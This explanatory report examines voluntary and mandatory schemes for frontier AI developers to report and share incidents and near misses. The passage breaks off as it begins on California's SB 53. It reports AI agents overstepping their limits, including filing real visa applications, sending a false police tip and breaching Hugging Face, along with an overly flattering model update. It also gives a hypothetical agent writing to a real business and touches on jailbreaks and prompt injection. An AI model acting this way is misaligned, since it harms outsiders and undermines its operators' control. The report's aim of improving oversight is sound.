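# Voluntary incident warning and disclosure schemes for frontier AI developers

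## What is a warning scheme for shared AI risks?

In a warning scheme for shared AI risks, companies that build advanced AI report their failures and close calls to an independent organisation, which compares the reports and warns anyone who may face the same hazard. NASA runs a well-known similar scheme for aviation, the voluntary and confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. Only some parts of such a scheme existed for AI by late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit funded by AI companies, ran a private information-sharing channel for its members, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which no single vendor would control.

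Demand for this kind of scheme is fairly broad. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do next. Better sharing of information about incidents and threats ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems.

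### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as frontier developers and mentions plans to add others.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set by its operator. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but did not become one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and its working definition covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to real events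 that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on the definition, as a case at Anthropic shows. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the company had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Wei and Heim would probably class this as a near miss because no harm followed, but it is an incident under a definition that counts broken limits. Anyone who adds up incidents from two sources therefore needs to check which definition each source applied.

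The visa case also looks like a control incident. In such an incident, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an attacker. US agencies use the term "SI control incident", where "SI" is the present administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. A single event can be both.

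Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A warning is a statement to those who can act that a hazard exists or is likely, with the grounds for it. Disclosure is the release of information about an incident or hazard by the party that holds it, to a chosen group or to the public. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, but to warn another company it would also have had to say which feature of that company's tests to look at. A neutral body is an organisation that issues such warnings and is not controlled by any one developer or by the authority that punishes violations. A regulator that can impose fines is therefore not neutral, and neither is a developer's own bug-reporting programme.

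### Where a warning scheme fits

The Frontier Model Forum complains that people treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one activity. Information sharing is a continuing, multidirectional exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It focuses on future risks and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government authority that a qualifying event has occurred, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of this work.

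A warning scheme combines elements of all of these. It collects accounts of particular events, as incident reporting does, but the recipient has no power to punish and reporting may be voluntary. The warnings it sends out are a form of information sharing. A warning is useful only if the company that receives it acts on it, ideally before there is any incident to respond to.

In practice, this classification starts to matter with near misses. The FMF would leave most of them to voluntary sharing because it argues that broad mandatory triggers would make serious reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, instead recommends extending the mandatory regimes to near misses. The FMF has an interest in opposing this, since the new duty would fall on its members.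 Its worry about candour is still reasonable, and the two positions are closer than they look because GovAI also wants trials of safe harbour, a legal promise that a qualifying report will reduce or remove specified penalties.

### How developers come to share a risk

A shared risk is a hazard that arises from the same causes at multiple developers, or that affects developers and outsiders who did not cause it. A risk can become shared in three main ways.

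Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and measured how often the pair had picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where every question had three wrong options, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, which is evidence against the idea that better models will fail more independently.

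Those models are old by now. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, and scored shared wrong answers on a scale where zero means chance and one means the maximum possible. It sorted pairs of models by how differently they generate text, which it estimated by compressing their outputs together (the more one output helps to compress the other, the more alike the two models are). The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086, so diversity helped, but even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. One suggested reason is overlapping training data.

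All of this concerns wrong answers on tests. It does not measure whether agents from different companies overstep their limits in the same circumstances, which is the information a warning scheme would most need. Two incidents in 2026 hint that they might. Anthropic's model went from a practice form to a live one, and OpenAI's agents, as GovAI recounts, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, agents acted on outside systems that they should not have touched. Neither company can determine from its own records whether the two failures had a common cause.

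Developers also rely on the same vendors and infrastructure. Irregular, a security firm, tests models and audits security for frontier AI laboratories and for governments, according to the conflict-of-interest statement in Gekker and colleagues' paper, three of whose authors work there. Suppose such a firm built a practice environment with a gap in it. Every client's agents might then meet the same gap, while each client saw only its own odd result. The firm would be best placed to notice the pattern and would have an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet about it. (The example is hypothetical. The statement establishes a common supplier, and nothing about a failure that spread through one.)

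Finally, an accident can hurt people who had no part in causing it, as when agents that Hugging Face did not build broke into the company. Rival developers can also face consequences. Hoefer writes that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other episodes in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and days later it put an official in charge of designing a process for this. Even a developer with a spotless record would have faced this demand. Anthropic's disclosure was probably not the only cause of the demand, since the Hugging Face breach was already public and the US standards institute, NIST, had held a workshop on AI incidents in May.

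### One near miss, from detection to follow-up

A hypothetical frontier developer, Alder, hires an outside firm to test a bookkeeping agent. The agent has a mailbox and instructions to send mail only to the made-up suppliers in a practice ledger. When one supplier never answers, the agent finds a real business with the same name and writes it a demand for payment. The message stays in the outgoing queue only because the mail server happens to be down.

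Alder must first decide what to monitor, and then how to classify what it finds. A message that never left is easy to overlook. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic took from July until late September to detect a message that did arrive, a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. Ordinary network monitoring may not capture unauthorised actions by agents at all, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises the findings of NIST's May workshop. If an engineer does find the message, Alder calls it a near miss because the supplier received nothing, though a stricter colleague could argue that the attempt itself broke the limit.

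Next, Alder decides whether to report, how soon and how fully. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and when the engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer elsewhere. Alder's lawyers will notice this too, so Alder may say nothing or send two vague sentences. The FMF also warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. Even a willing reporter can leave out important details. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collect little information in a standard form beyond the model's name, although the people who must fix the flaw also need to know the version and the product through which the user reached the model.

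The neutral body has to check the report and decide how much proof to require. Alder controls the logs and may already have deleted them. Rerunning the test may not help much, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, a problem raised at the NIST workshop. The body will receive fewer reports if it requires too much proof, but it will pass on mistakes if it requires too little.

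Suppose the body finds the account credible, and two earlier reports look similar. It must then decide whether all three describe the same kind of failure. The testing firm may have reported the same event separately, so the body could count one near miss twice. Differences in vocabulary can also hide a real match. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields, and their categories do not translate easily into one another. De-identification, the removal of details that would show who reported an event or where it happened, makes comparison harder still. If the body deletes the testing firm's name to protect Alder, it may remove the detail that reveals a common cause.

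The body then has to predict which deployments are at risk. Perhaps any agent with a working mailbox and a task full of stand-ins for real businesses is at risk. But the body has only three reports and doesn't know how many similar tests passed without incident, so it cannot calculate a rate. Three reports in a month might mean that the hazard is growing or that Alder has bought better monitoring.

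The body decides who receives the warning, when they receive it and how much detail it includes. A warning as brief as "Check outgoing mail during agent tests" gives nobody a reason to interrupt their work. A full account might let rivals recognise Alder or help an attacker, and Longpre and colleagues concede that centralising information about unrepaired flaws creates a target. Waiting for a fourth report would strengthen the grounds for a warning but leave the hazard in place in the meantime. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Warnings about such failures have to arrive before the test begins.

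Each company that receives the warning decides how to respond. Birch, another invented developer, is two weeks from a release that includes an agent with e-mail access. It can cut the agent off from live mail, delay the release, search its own queues for similar messages or carry on. Its engineers may honestly judge that their system is different. The warning may also arrive in an inbox that nobody is responsible for. The FMF has this situation in mind when it points out that having a mechanism to receive reports does not guarantee the capacity to act on them.

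At the follow-up stage some weeks later, the body has to decide whether to ask Birch what it did and what evidence to accept. GovAI recommends that developers be required to plan how they will fix their failures and that someone then verify the changes. Without verification, a developer could say "we have addressed this" however little it had changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the gap between reporting and mitigation as a structural limit of current practice. The body should also withdraw the warning if Alder's near miss turns out to have had a cause peculiar to Alder. Otherwise, Birch will have good reason to ignore the next one.

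### Honest reports and changed conduct

Most of what can go wrong in this example depends on whether companies tell the neutral body the truth and whether they change their conduct when it warns them. One can happen without the other. Alder could report everything while Birch ignored every warning, and the body would have excellent records but the same accidents would still happen. Or Birch could follow every warning while every developer withheld its worst cases, so that Birch spent its effort on minor faults. A rise in the number of reports is therefore no evidence that anyone has changed a test or delayed a release.

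Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Measures that improve developers' conduct may make them even less willing to share. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, observe that systems meant to serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The prospect of a fine, for example, deters the people whose reports the system needs. A body that could order Birch to postpone its release would have much less trouble getting its warnings obeyed, but Alder would have more reason to withhold information from that body, to protect its own release.

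## Which warning channels do frontier developers have now?

By late 2026, frontier developers had one working channel for warning each other, a private one at the Frontier Model Forum, and almost everything known about it came from the Forum itself. SAFE, which would collect reports of incidents and near misses, was still a draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stayed out of the alliance behind SAFE and were planning their own body.

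### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023 and gave it a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The first formal agreement came on 28 March 2025. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member firm signed it after the FMF had spent a year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

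The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions) and training data that someone has tampered with.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the identity of a suspected attacker or the technical traces of an attack.
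- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Sharing is voluntary, and the information goes only to member firms, so Hugging Face, for instance, could not have received a warning through this channel. The categories describe kinds of knowledge, so no particular event obliges a member to tell the others anything. Most of the FMF's examples involve an attacker. A member could presumably report an agent that left its test environment, either as a weakness or as evidence about autonomy, but none of the examples describes such a case.

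In two early uses mentioned in the 2025 announcement, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms about jailbreaking vulnerabilities that Anthropic had published and reports on malicious users that OpenAI had published. So the FMF can get a message to the right people, but these messages were easy to send because the companies were publishing the material anyway.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared how individual developers handle incidents. For each of the four signatories it assessed, it wrote of the agreement, "Details on implementation and use are unclear". It found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically shares incident data or model failures with others in the industry.

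The FMF's later documents cover only part of this. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the FMF reported that it had written protocols for all three categories and that members had used them, sharing security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask.

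Members use the channel, but it is not known how often or what happens afterwards. The update contains no count of reports and no example of one firm acting on another's warning. According to the update, the shared information has supported firms' efforts to improve safety, which could mean that a firm postponed a release or only that someone found the information interesting. The FMF has a good reason to keep the contents of reports secret, since attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks. That reason does not apply to the number of reports per year or the share that led a recipient to change something.

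The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its overview page *FMF Information Sharing*, whose latest entry dates from May 2026, includes no results from that pilot and lists the same three categories as before.

### Sharing information about copied models

A member has confirmed one use of the channel. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an older one, so that the new model acquires similar abilities at a much lower cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It is adversarial when an outsider extracts the outputs in bulk against the owner's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that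 it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

The companies have a safety argument for this work, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. They also have money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings.

Few subjects are easier for rivals to share. Each company is the victim of an outsider, so a report does not expose any failure that a customer or a court would hold against the company that reports it. Each also gains when its rivals defend themselves, because a cheap copy of anyone's model can undercut all of them. Alder, by contrast, would have had to describe its own agent's misconduct, and most of the benefit would have gone to its competitor Birch.

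The exchange was still limited, because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed them to share. The distillation work is decent evidence that fierce competitors can share information through the FMF, but weak evidence that they would use it to report their own control incidents.

### What SAFE would have companies report

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. It is a coalition of more than 100 companies and other organisations. On 4 August it published its draft of SAFE for comment. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the text. Unlike the FMF's agreement, the draft takes events as its starting point.

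Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out members' main duties. They would report incidents in which an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised.

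The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." If an agent believed it was working in a simulation, that belief would explain the incident, but the company would still have to report it. This rule matters because both of the year's best-known cases began in tests. Without it, a developer could classify a real intrusion as a test that had gone slightly wrong and not report it.

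The list works well for break-ins but less well for other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's agents clearly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission. The visa applications filed by Anthropic's model are harder to classify, because nobody had authorised the model to file them but the form it used is open to the public. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no obvious intrusion or leak. A developer could argue that the tip fell outside all three descriptions, even though it was a control incident that affected people outside the company. The gap probably exists because the draft comes from a security alliance.

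Members would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the harness, the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and act on them, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it has access to everything the agent does. Under such a rule, Alder would still control its logs, but it could no longer delete them without breaking its agreement.

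Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. They would also tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would receive a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would be made public within 30 days, and an account of the repairs within 90.

The 30-day public report has an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects to be sued will nearly always have a legal constraint, so this report may turn out to be the weakest of these duties. The four-day confidential report is more promising, although no deadline helps until someone notices the event. Four days leaves little time to finish a root-cause analysis, but a preliminary account can be enough to start comparing the event with other cases.

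SAFE would then look for failures that recur across reports and turn them into recommendations. The Linux Foundation says each review would cover the models, their safeguards, the tools and software around them, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. SAFE might publish reusable tests, rules for detecting a problem, recommended settings and policies that software can read. These would be easier to act on than written advice. For example, an engineer at Birch who received a test could run it that afternoon to find out whether Birch's agent has the same fault.

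The drafters want independent governance that represents the different groups involved, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". On paper, that would fit the definition of a neutral body. But the alliance has its own interests. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of a debate in Washington about regulating open and closed models. The alliance grew out of an open letter that asked the White House to support open-source AI. A developer that keeps its models closed might hesitate to report its worst failures to a group that campaigns for open ones, however fair the group's procedures are.

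### Who has joined the alliance

Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are members of the alliance. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not, according to Tech.eu's report of 9 October 2026. These four are among the six companies that the FMF lists as frontier developers, and they include both companies whose agents had escaped from tests.

OpenAI and Google had both signed the original open letter, so hostility alone does not explain their absence. When someone at a conference in Prague asked why OpenAI was missing, Weatherford replied that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation had a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet. He did not say whether OpenAI was in the queue. He also conceded that market pressures would lead some companies to ask whether this kind of sharing was good for them.

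Even if many software firms and banks joined, they would not make up for the missing developers. Companies that deploy agents can usefully report what they see in their own systems, and a victim such as Hugging Face can report a break-in. But only the developer sees what happens in its training runs and unreleased models, and it usually holds the records that would explain a failure.

Nothing public indicates that the alliance has adopted the draft. In early September, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) called it a proposed framework when the Linux Foundation took over the alliance that month. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to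 share.

His optimism rests on cybersecurity, where companies already exchange information about attacks, and the draft does not add a safe harbour for them. The analogy is limited because security teams mostly share what attackers did, as in the distillation case, while SAFE would require a developer to report what its own product did.

### The developers' plan for a standards body

The largest developers were working on a different idea, a safety standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held working-group meetings about it since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* also reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed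 the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to a second report by The Information, relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the leading developers had to set up a body even without the government's support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

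By late September the planned body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and was modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, for certifying outside auditors and for reporting safety incidents. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

A standard for incident reports under this plan would set out what companies should record and how soon, but someone would still have to receive the reports, compare them and warn others. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the authority would do that. Its enforcement powers were also undecided. It would not be a neutral body if it could fine and expel members, as FINRA can. Without those powers, it would be rather like the FMF, but with a set of rules.

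No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes the eleven weeks after Amodei's call as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

By then the leaders of two of the three companies were publicly asking for more than self-regulation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to give the government power to halt development of any model that becomes too powerful to contain easily. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called the same day for limits on how capable AI becomes relative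 to people.

That is a fair objection to any voluntary scheme, including his own company's plan for a standards body. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, saw the proposals as regulatory capture, because only large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules. Sacks's complaint partly applies to incident reporting too, since a company with a handful of engineers would find it burdensome to preserve every agent's records and file a report within four business days.

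In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined six governments and eight other AI companies, including Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to provide early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

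The membership of these groups only partly overlaps. Meta belongs to the FMF but has not joined the alliance, the Paris call or the talks on a standards body. Microsoft is in both the FMF and the alliance, and Mistral is in the alliance and the Paris call. Someone would have to pass a warning from one group to the next, and in February the FMF still listed compatibility with other reporting schemes among its plans.

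### Public reports and databases

Developers also publish some warnings themselves. OpenAI has published reports on malicious use of its models since February 2024. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with naming particular groups, counting the accounts it banned and describing the attackers' tactics in these reports. Anthropic has published similar reports, and Google published one in January 2025. The institute found none from Meta about its frontier models.

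Most of these reports also concern what outsiders did, but there are exceptions, such as OpenAI's report on an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update after finding that it made the model overly flattering, and published an explanation. The failure had already reached users, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. A company has more choice about whether to disclose a fault it catches internally.

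Public databases take in a much wider range of events. The AI Incident Database collects accounts, mostly from the press, of harm and near harm from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit an account, and editors group those about the same event. In one entry, a traffic camera in Britain misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a licence plate, and officials then fined an unrelated person. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news stories from around the world.

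Wei and Heim list several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, revealing new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers. Collections based on press reports are probably most useful for revealing new kinds of harm. They are much less useful for preventing repeats, because a journalist rarely knows which version of a model was running or what permissions it had. They also leave out almost every near miss inside a developer, such as Alder's unsent demand for payment, because nobody outside the company hears of it.

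The OECD has also written a common reporting framework, a shared set of questions about an incident that different organisations could use. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that two standards organisations, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on it. According to the article, the framework lacks information that security teams need. The article also separates accidental incidents from security incidents, which an attacker causes intentionally. Control incidents are hard to classify this way, since the break-in at Hugging Face had no attacker behind it. If a database filed the event under accidents, the security staff who most needed to read about it might miss it.

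Even experienced outside researchers who find a flaw in a model often do not know where to report it, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Developers may keep several inboxes for different kinds of report. Reporting a flaw to one developer does not alert the others, so a researcher who suspects that a flaw affects several companies' models has to contact each company separately and fill in a different form each time.

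### Where Alder could send its report

If Alder belonged to the FMF, it could describe its near miss there but would not have to, and Birch would hear about it only if it was also a member. SAFE might require a report if the final text counts an unsent message among its "certain near misses", but the scheme has not started, and Alder would have to join it first. The public databases would accept an account that Alder published, but Alder would lose its anonymity by publishing it.

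| Channel | Who reports | Who receives | Scope | Deadline | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement (in use) | Member firms | Other member firms | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | None made public | General summaries | None made public; sharing is voluntary |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, including developers, deployers, cloud providers and researchers | Affected organisations and SAFE | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing, certain near misses | Affected organisations as soon as possible; customers 72 hours; SAFE 4 business days; public report 30 days; repairs 90 days | Preliminary report where appropriate; shared recommendations | None announced; the stated aim is learning, not enforcement |
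| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Standards for testing, auditors and incident reports | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Developers' own reports | The developer | The public | Mostly misuse by outsiders | The developer's choice | Yes, as far as the developer chooses | None |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors, then the public | Harm and near harm from AI in use | None | Yes | None |
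| OECD monitor | News outlets, indirectly | The public | Incidents and hazards in the news | None | Yes | None |

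## What do governments require, and what stays voluntary?

By early December 2026, no US federal law specifically required a frontier developer to report a control incident. California and the European Union had reporting duties in force and New York's was about to start, but none of the three would cover a near miss as small as Alder's. The federal government had published voluntary practices but had also told companies, in much harsher language, that they must report, so companies had to guess whether it would treat reporting as voluntary or mandatory.

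### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The NSA is the US signals-intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cybersecurity.)

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit limits. The agent's action need not affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The false tip to the Philadelphia police clearly fits this definition, though a developer might have argued that SAFE's draft didn't require reporting it.

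The definition is also relevant to the disagreement at Alder over the payment demand that never left the mail queue. The agent broke its limit as soon as it wrote to a real supplier, so the federal text supports the stricter colleague's view, provided the action was "significant". The agencies leave severity scoring to future work, so for now each company decides what is significant.

A near miss requires only a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Alder's agent would have produced a near miss if it had looked up the real supplier's address and then stopped. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that the joint document does not include. An engineer who read only the release would probably leave Alder's message out.

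The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed. Suppose a hostile supplier had hidden a command in an email and Alder's agent had obeyed it (a prompt injection). The agencies would treat the demand for payment as an instructed action, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model deliberately built with a hidden trigger the same way. The distinction helps engineers because the two cases need different repairs, but it makes reporting harder. Alder might need days to find out whether an attacker was involved, and Birch would want a warning in either case.

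TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It also objects that the agencies wrote for developers, even though none of the outside organisations affected by agents in 2026 was training or evaluating one at the time. The second objection is overstated, because one of the ten practices directly addresses those organisations.

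That practice is the first of three on reporting. As The National Law Review summarises it, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. It should give their security staff timelines and transcripts, and pass on lessons to the other model developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers in the chain. Passing on lessons could do the most to reduce shared risks, because the testing firm that Alder hired has other clients and could check their tests for the same gap.

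Under the next practice, on reporting to government, a developer should first meet its legal obligations, such as any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. It can then volunteer information about control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did it, and any system it broke into. Birch would need this information too, to judge whether its own agent might do the same.

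Two summaries of the practice on public disclosure disagree. In the National Law Review's summary, developers share information when and where the law requires it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should share details where appropriate and as early as feasible. The second version fits a voluntary document better, since a company that must publish by law needs no encouragement. The practices themselves don't compel anyone to publish in either version.

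All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies say the document is not legal guidance. But the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. NIST also plans to adapt its main guide to incident response, possibly to cover malfunctions and unintended actions, and to study what AI incident reports should contain. It has set no deadlines for this work, according to MeriTalk.

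### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House had taken a harder line a week earlier. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had set up on 4 October, demanded immediate disclosure and called it a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Anadolu Agency account. That account mentions no penalty or means of checking compliance. The force's leaders also warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

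The demand seems to have had no legal basis of its own. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later the force's chairman, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His comment suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

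Companies still had reason to take the demand seriously. One of the force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. The force also planned a committee to coordinate the commission's work with that of the Justice Department and other agencies. A developer that kept quiet might annoy officials who could investigate it on other grounds, even if it broke no reporting rule.

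At the October meeting Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, got the job of building a process for developers to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". On 4 November he promised that the AI task force would set out all the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. No such list seems to have followed. On 12 November he reported progress to the task force on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but the published account gives no reporting triggers or deadlines.

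By November, within about a month of threatening to punish companies for late reports, officials on the force had begun to worry that the threat was discouraging reports. They urged government agencies to limit liability over cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. An unnamed official described this recommendation to Bloomberg, as relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA's account is narrower and describes options for protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, when they report incidents. It is therefore uncertain whether an AI developer could count on any protection, and nothing suggests that the agencies had adopted the advice.

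The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire in December. It protects companies that monitor their networks defensively and underpins the exchange of threat information.

In early December the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones did not include incident reporting. The force's 120 days end in February 2027, so Michael's process may still appear.

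### Duties in California, New York and the EU

Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI regulation. The binding American rules therefore come from the states.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

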